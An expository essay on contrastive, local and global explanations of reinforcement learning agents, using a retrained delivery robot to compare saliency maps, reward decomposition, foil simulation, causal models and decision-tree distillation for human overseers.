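# Contrastive and Local Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Agents

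## What there is to explain when an agent's behaviour changes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Researchers have applied it to games, robots, driving and the planning of medical treatment. In most current systems a neural network holds what the agent has learned, and nobody can tell from its many parameters how the agent will act or why. Explainable reinforcement learning is a fairly new field that tries to address this problem. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers and finds no agreed way of sorting them.

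Explanations are important to the overseer, the person who must judge an agent and decide whether to accept, correct or reject it. Developers retrain agents on new data or with altered rewards, and a retrained agent may act differently from the version the overseer knew. The overseer then has to find out where the two versions behave differently, whether the difference matters and what caused it. An explanation of a single decision may help, and so may a description of how the agent acts in general. Either can be given alone or as a comparison with an alternative.

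### States, actions, rewards and policies

Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, a short introduction to the field, describes the basic setting as a loop. At each time step, the agent receives a representation of its situation, called the state, and takes one of the actions available in that state. One step later, it receives a reward, a single number, and enters a new state. The reward and the new state depend on the old state and the action, and may also depend on chance. The reward evaluates the action taken but does not show which action would have been best, so the agent has to try several.

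An agent's policy, usually written π, is the rule it uses to pick actions. In Barto's general definition, a policy assigns a probability to each possible action in every state. A deterministic policy is simpler and is enough for most purposes here. It gives one action per state, written π(s) = a.

An agent that always chose the largest immediate reward would often do badly, because a step that is penalised now may lead to a large reward later. A reinforcement learning agent therefore tries to maximise the return, which is the total reward from the present step onwards. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less in tasks that might go on for ever. If every run ends, as a delivery does, the factor can be 1 and the return is a plain sum.

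The last basic notion is the Q-value:

Q(s, a) = the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …, if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards still to come. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy only needs to take the action with the highest Q-value, which Barto calls the greedy action. In practice, a learned Q-value is an estimate for a particular policy and set of rewards. If the rewards change, the Q-values change too, whether or not the agent then acts differently.

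### A delivery robot before and after retraining

Suppose a robot carries parcels to an office in a building of 100 squares. The state is the robot's square, and the actions are moves to neighbouring squares. The robot gets a reward of 10 for a delivery and loses 1 per step. At one junction it can take a wet route or a dry route. The wet route takes 2 steps and has a 10% chance of slipping. If the robot slips, it receives a penalty but still makes the delivery. The dry route takes 4 steps and has no risk.

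With a slip penalty of 10, the wet route is worth 10 − 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 7 and the dry route is worth 10 − 4 = 6, so the robot takes the wet route. The developers then raise the penalty to 40 and retrain. The wet route is now worth 10 − 2 − 0.1 × 40 = 4 and the dry route is still worth 6, so the robot takes the dry route. The old and new versions choose the same action on the other 99 squares.

The junction is thus the only disagreement state, a state in which the two policies choose different actions, so the robot's behaviour changes only there. The Q-values change in other states too. One square before the junction, the step towards it has a Q-value of 6 for the old robot (7, less 1 for the step) and 5 for the new one, yet both take it. An overseer who compared the two versions' Q-values square by square would find many differences that have no effect on how the robot moves.

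The example is close to one in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022). In that example, an agent has to fetch a key and open a lock in a grid where some squares are ice, and stepping onto the ice carries a small probability of a large penalty. An agent that crosses the ice looks reckless to someone who doesn't know that it puts speed before safety.

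### Four kinds of explanation

A local explanation concerns one decision in one state, while a global explanation concerns how the agent acts across its states. A saliency map, which highlights the parts of the agent's input that weighed in a decision, is local in Gajcin and Dusparic's classification, and a decision tree that imitates the entire policy is global. The boundary is not entirely sharp, because someone who has the tree can follow its branches to any single decision. Saulières classes such trees as explanations of the policy only because the tree is the method's main output. Saulières also treats a sequence of steps, such as one whole trip by the robot, as a third target of explanation alongside the action and the policy.

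The other distinction is between explanations that mention an alternative and explanations that do not. A contrastive explanation is an answer to "why this rather than that?", and the "that" is the foil. For whole policies, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, put the distinction in exact terms. A complete explanation is a readable function that returns the agent's action for every state:

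e(s) = π(s)

A contrastive explanation also takes in a second policy, one the user already knows, and returns an action only where the two differ:

e(s) = π(s) where π(s) ≠ π_known(s), and "same as the known policy" everywhere else

A known policy in this role is a reference policy. For a retrained agent the old version is the obvious candidate.

Scope and contrast are independent, so they combine to give four kinds of explanation, listed below for the new robot.

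| | Without a foil | With a foil |
|---|---|---|
| Local | "At the junction the robot takes the dry route because it expects a total of 6 from it: 10 for the delivery, less 4 for the steps." | "At the junction the robot takes the dry route rather than the wet one because it expects 6 from the dry and 4 from the wet. The wet route saves two steps, but a 10% risk of losing 40 outweighs them." |
| Global | "Here is a map of the building with an arrow on each of the 100 squares. The arrow at the junction points down the dry route." | "The robot acts as the old version did, except at the junction, where it takes the dry route rather than the wet one." |

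All four explanations are true. Neither local explanation shows that the robot used to do something else, so an overseer who had only those would not learn of the change. The change appears in the map of arrows as one arrow among a hundred, and the overseer has to find it by comparing the map with an older one or with memory. The global contrastive explanation states only the change, so it is very short but useless to anyone who never knew the old robot.

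The labels also do not show that both local explanations give reasons, while the two global ones, as Narayanan and colleagues define them, only list actions. Global contrastive explanations can also include outcomes. *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations* (Yao, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2022) pairs each difference in action with an expected difference in outcome, which may be better, worse or unknown. For the robot, the explanation would be that it takes the dry route instead of the wet one at the junction, and so is expected to take two more steps and not slip.

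All four kinds appeared together in an early user study. Van der Waa and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences*, showed 82 people example explanations of either the agent's next action or its policy. Some explanations contrasted the agent's choice with the second-best action or policy, and others listed all the consequences. Participants preferred explanations that addressed the policy and gave ample information. The study is weak evidence for an overseer's purposes because it measured what people liked and because, as van der Waa and colleagues note, the case was so simple that the best next action was mostly obvious already.

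### Why people ask "why this rather than that?"

The idea that explanations need a foil comes from philosophy. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, starts by observing that the same cause can explain an event to one person and not to another. A peasant in India may explain a famine by the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government's failure to store food. Lipton thinks they are answering different questions. The drought explains why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of stored food explains why it struck India rather than other countries.

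Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) holds that to explain something is to give a cause of it. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) quotes his requirement that an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of the case where Q did not happen. If Smith had untreated syphilis and Jones did not, the syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis. If Jones had it too, it does not explain the contrast, although it is still a cause of Smith's illness.

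Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought this work and a large body of psychology to computer scientists. The first major finding he lists is that people ask why P happened instead of some Q, even when they leave Q unspoken. One reason is that they mostly ask about things that surprise them, and what they had expected becomes Q, the foil. Another is that a contrastive question can be answered more briefly. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. To explain why it labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", one can point to the six legs alone, whereas a full account of the label would also have to cover eyes, wings and stinger. The foil also indicates which part of the system the questioner does not understand.

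People often leave the foil unstated, even though a good answer depends on it. In Miller's example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave it shut, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since the heat would explain either action. Similarly, "The robot takes the dry route because that leads to the office" is true, but it doesn't explain why the robot doesn't take the wet route, which leads there too.

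Not everyone accepts that all explanation is contrastive. *Explaining Explanations in AI* cites the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts it and thinks older theories of explanation can handle contrasts anyway. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber also recognise plain questions with no hidden foil, which people ask out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, and that they connect contrastive questions with unexpected events. Their view fits an overseer's situation fairly well, since someone meeting an agent for the first time may just want to know what it does, while someone whose familiar agent has started to behave oddly already has a foil in mind.

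There are two reasons for caution in applying this to whole policies. First, in a passage that Miller quotes, Lipton requires the fact and foil to have largely similar histories, because otherwise we do not know where to begin. A robot that acts differently on one square in 100 easily meets that condition, but one that acts differently on 60 may not. Second, Miller deliberately concentrates on "everyday" explanations of particular events. People's preference for a contrast when they ask about one event does not show that they can make better use of a contrast between two entire policies.

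### Two foils under one name

Papers on reinforcement learning use "contrastive" for comparisons with two kinds of foil. In some, the foil is another action the same agent could have taken in the same state. Gajcin and Dusparic describe several methods of this type. For example, Madumal and colleagues answer "why a rather than b?" by tracing the chains of effects that lead from each action through a causal model of the environment. Juozapaitis and colleagues use reward decomposition, which splits a Q-value into the parts contributed by each kind of reward. In other papers, the foil is another policy. Yao and colleagues aim to explain the difference between two policies instead of explaining each one separately. Narayanan and colleagues compare the agent with a policy the user has already learned, and note that most earlier contrastive work in the field compared the consequences of single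 actions.

Some methods belong partly to both groups. Van der Waa and colleagues take a question about an alternative course of action, turn the alternative into a foil policy, and follow both the foil and the agent's policy from the same state for a set number of steps. The explanation consists of what happens on one path but not the other. The foil is a policy, but the comparison covers only what follows from that one state.

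The choice of foil determines which numbers the overseer sees. If the foil is the wet route, the overseer compares the new robot's value for the dry route, 6, with its value for the wet route, 4. If the foil is the old robot, the overseer compares the new robot, which takes the dry route and values it at 6, with the old robot, which took the wet route and valued it at 7.

A typology by Van Bouwel and Weber, which Miller reproduces, helps keep these questions apart. One can ask why a thing has one property rather than another, why one thing has a property while a second thing has a different one, or why a thing has one property at one time and a different one at another. "Why does the robot go dry rather than wet?" has the first form. The question about the old and new versions has the second form if we treat them as two robots, and the third if we treat them as a single robot before and after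 retraining.

Lipton's work suggests that the old version has a practical advantage as a foil. He points out that many contrasts are between things that can both happen. Jones, for example, could have fallen ill as well as Smith. Lipton's account works smoothly only where there are two actual cases to compare, one with the effect and one without it. Retraining provides both cases, since the developers can put the two versions on the same square and watch. When the foil is an action the agent did not take, there is no second case to watch, so the overseer has to rely on a simulation or on the agent's own estimate of what the wet route would have brought.

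### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

The terms "foil" and "counterfactual" also cause confusion. Miller distinguishes them by what each one changes. A foil is a different outcome, such as the robot taking the wet route. A counterfactual, in the sense that matters for causation, is a case in which the cause is absent, such as the floor being dry everywhere. Yao and colleagues draw a similar distinction. For them, a contrastive explanation concerns why one outcome occurred instead of another, and a counterfactual explanation concerns how the past would have to differ for the outcome to change.

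Contrastive and counterfactual explanations give an overseer different information. The contrastive explanation of the robot's choice is that it expects 6 from the dry route and 4 from the wet. A counterfactual explanation identifies what would have changed the choice. The wet route is worth 8 minus the chance of slipping times the penalty, so it beats the dry route when that product is below 2. The robot would therefore have taken the wet route if the penalty had been under 20, or if the penalty had stayed at 40 and the chance of slipping had been under 5%.

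Authors still use "foil" and "counterfactual" loosely. Miller notes that some writers call the foil "the counterfactual case", and his own list of findings does the same a few pages before he tells readers to keep the terms separate. The usage is loose partly because the two overlap. In the definition that Gajcin and Dusparic take from work on classifiers, a counterfactual explanation starts from an input x that produced output y and looks for the smallest change to x that would produce a desired output y′. The desired output is a foil, and the change to the input is the counterfactual in the strict sense.

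Gajcin and Dusparic argue that this definition, as it stands, does not fit reinforcement learning, because an agent's decision can depend on its goals, its plans and events outside the current input. The robot's input, for example, is just the square it stands on, so the only way to change the input is to put the robot on another square, which does not explain its choice. The penalty and the chance of slipping do affect the choice, but neither is part of the state.

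### What the overseer wants to know

An overseer who hears that the robot has been retrained has five questions, which are easy to confuse. The first is what changed, and the answer is that the robot now takes the dry route instead of the wet one. The second is where its behaviour changed. It changed only at the junction, which is 1% of the squares, but that percentage is a poor measure of how much the change matters. If every trip passes through the junction, every delivery now takes two more steps.

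Whether the new version is better depends on how it is measured. With a penalty of 10 per slip, the switch lowers the expected return from 7 to 6. With a penalty of 40, it raises the return from 4 to 6. If the overseer simply compares each version's expected return at the junction, the drop from 7 to 6 looks like a decline but only reflects the larger slip penalty. The overseer may also care about something the reward leaves out. Yao and colleagues describe a fitness app that aims to increase physical activity while its user wants to lose fat. Similarly, the building manager may mind late parcels more than the penalty of 1 per step reflects.

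The reason for the change also needs explaining. Gajcin and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that two policies may disagree because they have different preferences or because one is less able than the other. Here the two versions differ in preference, since the developers raised the slip penalty and both versions can drive either route. But a robot that had never properly learned to steer on a wet floor might also take the dry route, so the overseer could not tell from the switch alone whether the new version differed in preference or in ability.

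Finally, the overseer wants to know what the robot will do next. If the building stays the same, the overseer can predict every move by knowing the old version and the one exception. But suppose a new short cut opens that saves two steps at a 3% risk of slipping. Neither the map of arrows nor the one exception covers it. An overseer who had concluded that the robot now avoids wet floors would expect it to avoid the short cut. However, a robot trained with the new penalty in the altered building would learn to take it, because the expected penalty for slipping is 0.03 × 40 = 1.2, which is less than the saving of 2.

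## The case for explaining single decisions

An overseer's first question is usually about a single decision rather than the whole policy. The robot has just done something odd, such as turning away from the shortest route to the office, and the overseer wants to know why before letting it continue. A local explanation addresses that decision. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) reports that Lim, Dey and Avrahami found "why" and "why not" to be the explanatory questions people ask most.

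Explaining one decision also has practical advantages. The explanation is short, because it covers one state and a handful of actions. It is also easy to check. If the new robot estimates a return of 6 for the dry route and 4 for the wet one, the developers can send it down each route a few hundred times and compare the average returns with the estimates. It takes little work, since nobody has to examine the other 99 squares or keep a working copy of the old robot. It can also give a reason for the decision. A map of arrows shows where the robot turns, but to change the turn, the overseer has to know whether it comes from the slip penalty, the step penalty or a fault in training.

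The methods differ mainly in what they require. Some work on any trained agent, while others need a simulator or must be built into the agent from the start of training.

### Saliency maps

Saliency maps require the least. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) made them for agents that play Atari games from the screen image. Each agent's network outputs a score for every action, which determines the move, and an estimate of the future return. The method measures how much each part of the image affects these outputs.

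1. Make a blurred copy of the current frame.
2. Choose a point and replace the area around it with the same area of the blurred copy, fading back to the original further out.
3. Run the altered frame through the network and record how far the outputs move.
4. Repeat this for points all over the frame, and colour each point by the size of the change.

Let I be the frame, A the blurred copy, and M a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen point and falls towards 0 away from it. Pixel by pixel, the altered frame is

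I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

If u(I) is the list of action scores for frame I, the saliency of the point is

S = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

Using the estimated return instead of the scores gives a second map, showing how the agent values its situation. Greydanus and colleagues blur the area because a plain grey square would add edges that weren't in the picture. Blurring the ball in Pong only makes its position less certain. They compute a score at every fifth pixel, so an 80-by-80 frame takes 256 altered copies. The method needs access to the network's inputs and outputs, but no simulator or retraining.

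The most useful result from Greydanus and colleagues concerns agents that play alike for different reasons. They added pixels to the top of each frame that showed the move an expert agent would most likely make. They trained some agents on these frames and others on frames where the extra pixels were random. They could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps showed clearly which agents relied on the hints. In Ms. Pac-Man, where their agents played badly, the maps showed that the agents were not tracking the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the rewards, and they found that an agent was not penalized when a ghost caught it.

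The weak point is inferring the agent's reason from a coloured map. In Pong, the agent often won with a shot its opponent could not return. While it set up this shot, the map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting the fixed movements of the ball and the opponent. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) lists this conclusion among 46 claims about Atari agents, all drawn from saliency maps in 11 papers, and records no experiment to support it. The claim may be right, but other explanations of the agent's behaviour could fit the same map.

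*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) points out a further ambiguity in saliency maps for agents that output Q-values. Each Q-value reflects both how good the state is and how good the action is, so a bright patch may mark something that affects the agent's prospects in general but not its choice of action.

The delivery robot's only input is the square it stands on, so a saliency map would have no image to highlight. If the robot had a camera, the map might well highlight the wet floor at the junction. But a map for the old robot could highlight the same floor, since that robot also lost something when it slipped. The map would not show whether the wet floor counted for or against the route, or by how much.

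### Reward decomposition

Reward decomposition gives both the direction and the amount. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, note that a Q-value lumps together everything good and bad that the agent expects. Their remedy is to keep the kinds of reward apart from the beginning. The environment reports a separate reward of each kind at every step, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each. The agent still acts on the sum:

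Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + Q₃(s, a) + …

The robot has three kinds of reward, so its Q-values at the junction break down as follows.

| | Delivery | Steps | Slips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry route | 10 | −4 | 0 | 6 |
| Wet route | 10 | −2 | −4 | 4 |
| Dry minus wet | 0 | −2 | +4 | +2 |

The first row on its own is a local explanation without a foil. The last row is a contrastive one, which Juozapaitis and colleagues call a reward difference explanation. The delivery does not affect the choice, because the robot makes it on either route. The two extra steps count against the dry route, but the slips it avoids outweigh them.

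Three rewards are easy to take in, but Juozapaitis and colleagues mention an agent for the video game Dota 2 whose reward is a sum of more than ten. They define a minimal sufficient explanation as the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Suppose the differences between two actions are +3, +3, +1, −4 and −1. The disadvantages add up to 5, so the two +3s are enough and the explanation leaves out the +1. A second set contains the fewest disadvantages needed to show that every advantage in the first set is necessary. If we drop either +3, the −4 alone outweighs the other, so the second set contains only the −4. The user therefore sees three numbers instead of five. For the robot, the explanation consists of the slips on one side and the steps on the other.

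These numbers help only if they are accurate, and an obvious way of learning them gives wrong values. HRA, an earlier method designed to speed up learning, calculates each part of the Q-value as if the agent will afterwards do whatever is best for that part alone. When the robot is one square before the junction, the part for steps is −3, based on the wet route, and the part for slips is 0, based on the dry route. With 10 for the delivery, the sum is 7, as if the robot could take the short route and keep its wheels dry. In fact it will take the dry route, so the correct parts are 10, −5 and 0, which add up to 5.

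Juozapaitis and colleagues fix this by instead updating every part on the assumption that the agent takes the action that is best for the total. They prove that the parts converge to the correct values for the best policy when the agent stores its values in a table. They have no such proof for neural networks, but in a small grid world where they could calculate the true values, the learned parts came very close to them.

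In the same grid world, an agent trained with HRA stopped directly below a treasure and drove into a wall until time ran out. Its decomposed values showed why. Taking the treasure would end the run, and the gold part of the Q-value was calculated as if the agent could still fetch some gold first, so every move that avoided the treasure had a higher value than the one that took it. The method also exposed a problem in agents that worked well. In Lunar Lander, a simulation of landing a spacecraft, agents that landed safely based their decisions almost entirely on shaping rewards, the small bonuses and penalties that designers add to guide learning. The real goals of landing and not crashing had hardly any influence, even close to the ground.

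Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prefer reward decomposition to saliency maps because it is part of the agent's decision-making, whereas a saliency map is produced afterwards and may not reflect what the agent learned. They trained their own agents with HRA, and the bars they showed users were faithful in that the agents acted on those numbers. By the argument of Juozapaitis and colleagues, however, the same bars may be poor predictions of the rewards the agents would go on to collect. An overseer can therefore use them to understand why the agent acted, but they may be unreliable for predicting what will happen next.

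Reward decomposition needs a reward that splits into parts people understand, and developers have to build the decomposition in before training. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the method from agents that choose actions by their Q-values to a broad class of actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy and a value estimate together.

### Playing out the alternative

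Overseers may care less about how the agent arrived at its numbers than about what would have happened if it had acted differently. Van der Waa and colleagues answer such questions by simulating a foil policy alongside the agent's own. To build the foil policy from a question such as "Why don't you take the wet route?", they train a second set of Q-values that reward the suggested actions, and add them to the agent's own:

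Q_foil(s, a) = Q_agent(s, a) + Q_question(s, a)

The extra reward is just large enough for the suggested action to beat the agent's usual choice. It shrinks with distance from the state the user asked about, in proportion to exp(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance and σ sets how far the suggestion's influence extends. The foil policy therefore follows the suggestion for a while, then gradually returns to the agent's normal behaviour. Van der Waa and colleagues prefer this to forcing the agent through the user's exact moves, because the simulation shows what the agent would do if it favoured the user's suggestion.

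Classifiers then translate the simulated states and outcomes into terms such as "next to the forest" or "in a trap". The method requires trained classifiers, some extra training for each question, and a model of how the environment responds to actions, which may also have to be learned.

Chance events can make the answer misleading. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest following the most probable transition at each step. On the wet route, the most probable outcome is that the robot doesn't slip. The explanation would then compare a 2-step route to the office with a 4-step one, and the robot's choice of the longer route would look like a mistake because the 10% risk that explains it would be missing. They also mention building a full chain of possible states with their probabilities, which an overseer concerned with rare accidents would need.

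*Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023) presents Contrastive Highlights, a method that shows the alternatives on screen. At every state in a run, the software records the agent's preferred and second-best actions. It makes the agent take the second-best action, then follow its normal policy for k steps. It then returns the agent to the original state to continue as it would have. The user sees the two paths side by side. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) covers COViz, a closely related method.

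A run contains too many states to show them all, so Contrastive Highlights ranks them by

importance = |V(last state on the chosen path) − V(last state on the alternative path)|

where V is the return the agent expects from a state onwards. This measure ignores whatever happens before the last state. If k is 4 or more, both of the robot's routes have ended at the office, so the importance of the junction is 0, even though one route carries a risk of losing 40 on the way. A user who asks about the junction directly can still see both paths. The method needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, which is easy in a video game and often impossible with a physical robot.

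Saliency maps can also be contrastive. Zuo and colleagues (2025) developed VisionMask, which learns to highlight the parts of the input that favour the chosen action over the alternatives.

### Tracing causes

Madumal and colleagues base their explanations on a diagram of causes and effects. They use a version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies, simplified to four actions and nine variables. Each arrow in the diagram links two variables and is labelled with an action. Building a supply depot, for example, raises the number of depots, which affects the size of the army, which affects how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys. People draw the arrows by hand, and a regression model learns the strength of each effect from the agent's experience during training.

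To explain why the agent took an action, the method follows the arrows from that action to the reward. It reports only the first effect, the last variables before the reward, and the reward itself. For a "why not" question, it does the same for the foil and keeps only what differs. Suppose a user asks why the agent built a supply depot and not a barracks. The agent has one depot, and the model calculates that a barracks would be the better choice if the agent had three. The explanation is therefore that the agent needs more depots to reach its goal of destroying enemy units and buildings.

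Drawing the diagram takes expert knowledge. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) removes that step by discovering the arrows from data, but someone must still divide the environment into variables, which are not provided when the agent sees only pixels.

A more serious difficulty is that the learned effects describe the environment, not the agent. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up to this work, acknowledges that the explanations therefore show why an action would be a good idea rather than why the agent chose it. If the robot took the dry route only because it had never learned to steer on a wet floor, a causal model of the building could still justify the choice on the grounds that it avoids slips, and an overseer looking for faults could miss this one.

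The follow-up solves this by training a small decision tree to imitate the agent. The explanation uses the conditions that lead to the chosen action in the tree and that also lie on the causal chain from the action. For a "why not" question, the method adjusts the values in the tree until the tree's prediction changes. In one example, the agent has three barracks, and the tree switches to building another when the number falls just below two. This is a counterfactual explanation in the strict sense because it identifies a change in the state that would have changed the action.

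The method also predicts the later action that the current one makes possible, which the paper calls the distal action. For instance, the agent trains marines so that it can attack. The idea came from 240 explanations that people wrote about agents, in which they often referred to what the agent would do next.

The explanation's quality depends on how well the small tree imitates the agent. Across six test environments, the tree correctly predicted between 68% and 97% of the agents' actions, doing best in StarCraft II and worst in a simulation of a two-legged walker. When the tree predicts wrongly, its conditions are for an action the agent did not take.

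### Building the explanation into the agent

Another way to avoid that gap is to make the agent decide on the basis of quantities that people understand. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, have the designer choose a list of features, such as fuel used or damage to a base. For each action, the agent predicts the future total of every feature if it takes that action and follows its policy afterwards. A second network, C, combines these predictions into a Q-value:

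Q(s, a) = C(F₁(s, a), F₂(s, a), F₃(s, a), …)

For the robot, suitable features would be deliveries, steps and slips. It would predict 1, 4 and 0 for the dry route and 1, 2 and 0.1 for the wet one. If C multiplied these by 10, −1 and −40 and added the results, the Q-values would be 6 and 4 as before. The overseer could now also compare the routes in physical units: the dry route would take two more steps per trip and cause one fewer slip in every ten trips. Lin and colleagues describe reward decomposition as the special case in which the features are the rewards themselves and the rule for combining them is known.

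In general, C is a neural network, so no fixed weight attaches to each feature. Lin and colleagues handle this with integrated gradients, a technique originally for scoring how much each feature of an input matters relative to a baseline input. They take the rejected action as the baseline, move in a straight line from its predictions to those for the chosen action, and average the slope of C with respect to each feature along the way. That average, θᵢ, serves as the weight, and the contributions then add up exactly to the difference in Q-values:

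Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = θ₁ΔF₁ + θ₂ΔF₂ + θ₃ΔF₃ + …

where ΔFᵢ is the difference between the two actions in feature i. Lin and colleagues call an explanation sound if it has this property. They criticise saliency maps for lacking any such standard. They also object that the simulations of van der Waa and colleagues have no tie to the agent's own calculation, and can be expensive or impossible to run. The objection about the agent's calculation has force for someone debugging the agent, but less for someone who only wants to know where the other route leads.

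A sound explanation is guaranteed to account for the agent's preference, but the predictions behind it can still be wrong. Lin and colleagues therefore tested the predictions against simulated runs and found that the error was small by the end of training. In their three test environments, the agents also performed about as well as ordinary ones or better, which suggests that the extra structure need not make an agent worse.

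The explanations revealed specific faults. In Cart Pole, an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright without leaving the track. Near the right-hand edge, the agent pushed left, mainly because of the cart's position, as it should. When Lin and colleagues mirrored the situation, the agent again pushed left, this time towards the left-hand edge, and the explanation was the pole's angle. The agent had never learned that the left edge was dangerous.

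In a strategy game that Lin and colleagues built, the agent lost a base that it had enough money to defend. The explanation showed that the agent predicted a benefit from defending the base but a larger one from a later attack elsewhere. The agent had probably never lost this way to the opponent it trained against.

These examples make a good case for local explanations, since each one leads from a single bad decision to something the developers can fix. But the Cart Pole fault was found only because someone thought to try the mirrored state.

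### Finding a change in behaviour

After retraining, the overseer has a different problem, which is to notice whether the robot's behaviour has changed. In a local contrastive explanation of the new robot, the 6 and the 4 both come from the new policy. The explanation can therefore be correct, even at the square where the behaviour changed, without showing the overseer that anything changed.

Using the old action as the foil only partly solves this. Most of these methods calculate the foil's value by assuming that the new agent takes that action once and then returns to its own policy. In a building where the robot could turn round on the wet route, it might take one step onto the wet floor and come straight back. The overseer would then learn how much worse a brief detour is, but nothing about the old robot's plan. The foil policy of van der Waa and colleagues follows the alternative for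 longer, but to ask for it, someone still has to know what the old robot did.

Local methods can show a change in an agent if the overseer applies them to both versions in the same state. Greydanus and colleagues did this with copies of their agents saved every ten million frames of training. In Space Invaders, half-trained agents concentrated on the shield in front of their ship and appeared to fire without aiming, while later ones picked out targets. But the researchers had to choose the frames themselves, and an overseer comparing two versions usually doesn't know which states to choose. Septon, Huber and colleagues note that a local explanation doesn't show how the agent behaves in other contexts.

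We can calculate how likely an overseer is to miss a change by inspecting states at random. Suppose the agent has N states, its action has changed in d of them, and the overseer inspects n different states. The chance of missing every change is

P(miss) = C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n states out of N. The robot has 100 squares and one change, so an overseer who inspects 20 squares misses it with a probability of 80%. Getting that down to 5% would take 95 squares. If five squares had changed, 20 inspections would miss all of them 32% of the time.

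In larger problems, the number of inspections needed depends mostly on the share of states that changed. If 100 of 10,000 states changed, an overseer needs to inspect about 300 to reduce the chance of missing every change to 5%. These figures are optimistic, because an overseer may not recognise a change on seeing it.

Defenders of local explanations can reply that overseers don't choose squares at random, since Miller found that people mostly ask about things that surprise them. An overseer who has watched the old robot take the wet route every day will notice the first time it turns the other way, and will then learn more from a single question at the junction than from any number of random inspections.

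This reply works if the overseer sees the changed decision and knows what the old version would have done, but neither is certain. Watching one trip is enough if every trip passes through the junction, but if only one in 50 does, an overseer who watches 20 trips has a 67% chance of never seeing the robot there. An agent with millions of states may change mainly in situations that rarely arise, so the first surprising decision the overseer sees may cause an accident.

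Surprise also depends on where the overseer's expectations come from. An overseer who remembers the old robot will find the dry route strange, but one who thinks robots should stay off wet floors will find it sensible and ask nothing. The second overseer would have questioned the old robot every day, because they are surprised when a robot's behavior differs from common sense, which may have nothing to do with retraining.

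Software could choose which decisions to explain instead, but it would need the right criterion. Contrastive Highlights selects states where the agent's two best actions lead to very different prospects, but retraining can also change the agent's action where the two prospects are almost equal. If the developers had raised the slip penalty to 21 rather than 40, the wet route would be worth 5.9 and the dry route 6. The robot would still change its route, but a search for large differences would miss the junction.

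## The case for describing the whole policy

An overseer with a complete explanation doesn't have to choose which decisions to ask about, and can look up what the robot will do on a square nobody has thought to inspect. Sets of clips offer a weaker form of this advantage. As *Summarizing agent strategies* argues, they show the agent in a range of scenarios, so users don't have to think of many queries of their own.

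Readers also don't need to remember an earlier version to understand a complete explanation, so it is as useful to a building manager who started last week as to one who knew the old robot. It also includes faults that remain after retraining. If both versions drive too close to a staircase, a description of only the changes would omit this.

A complete explanation can be used to prove that an agent never does something. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) did this for a simplified version of Pong in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. They copied a neural network's policy into a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests on the state that ends in an action. The tree played perfectly in trials, but a solver searching for starting positions from which the paddle could miss the ball found one near the edge of the screen. They added a test at the top of the tree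 to choose a safer action near the edge, and the solver then confirmed that the tree never loses. No number of explanations of individual decisions could have established this.

The proof applies to the tree but not the network. The network did not have this particular fault, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it had others. The guarantee is therefore useful only if developers use the tree to control the agent.

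### Copying the policy into a readable model

Some researchers train agents whose policies are readable from the start, such as rules or short programs. Saulières lists 54 works of this kind. In another 34, researchers train an ordinary agent and then copy its policy into a readable model, which is called distillation. Half of those 34 works use decision trees.

The method of Bastani and colleagues, called VIPER, builds its tree in rounds.

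1. Run the network in the environment, and record the states it reaches and the actions it takes.
2. Train a tree to choose the same actions.
3. Run the tree, and record what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches.
4. Add these records to the earlier ones and train a new tree on all of them.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and keep the best tree.

The third step is needed because the tree's mistakes take it into states that the network would never have reached, and it has to learn what to do there. Before training each tree, VIPER also resamples the records so that a state appears more often if a mistake there would be costly. The weight of a state is

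w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the return the network expects from the state and the second term is the Q-value of its worst action.

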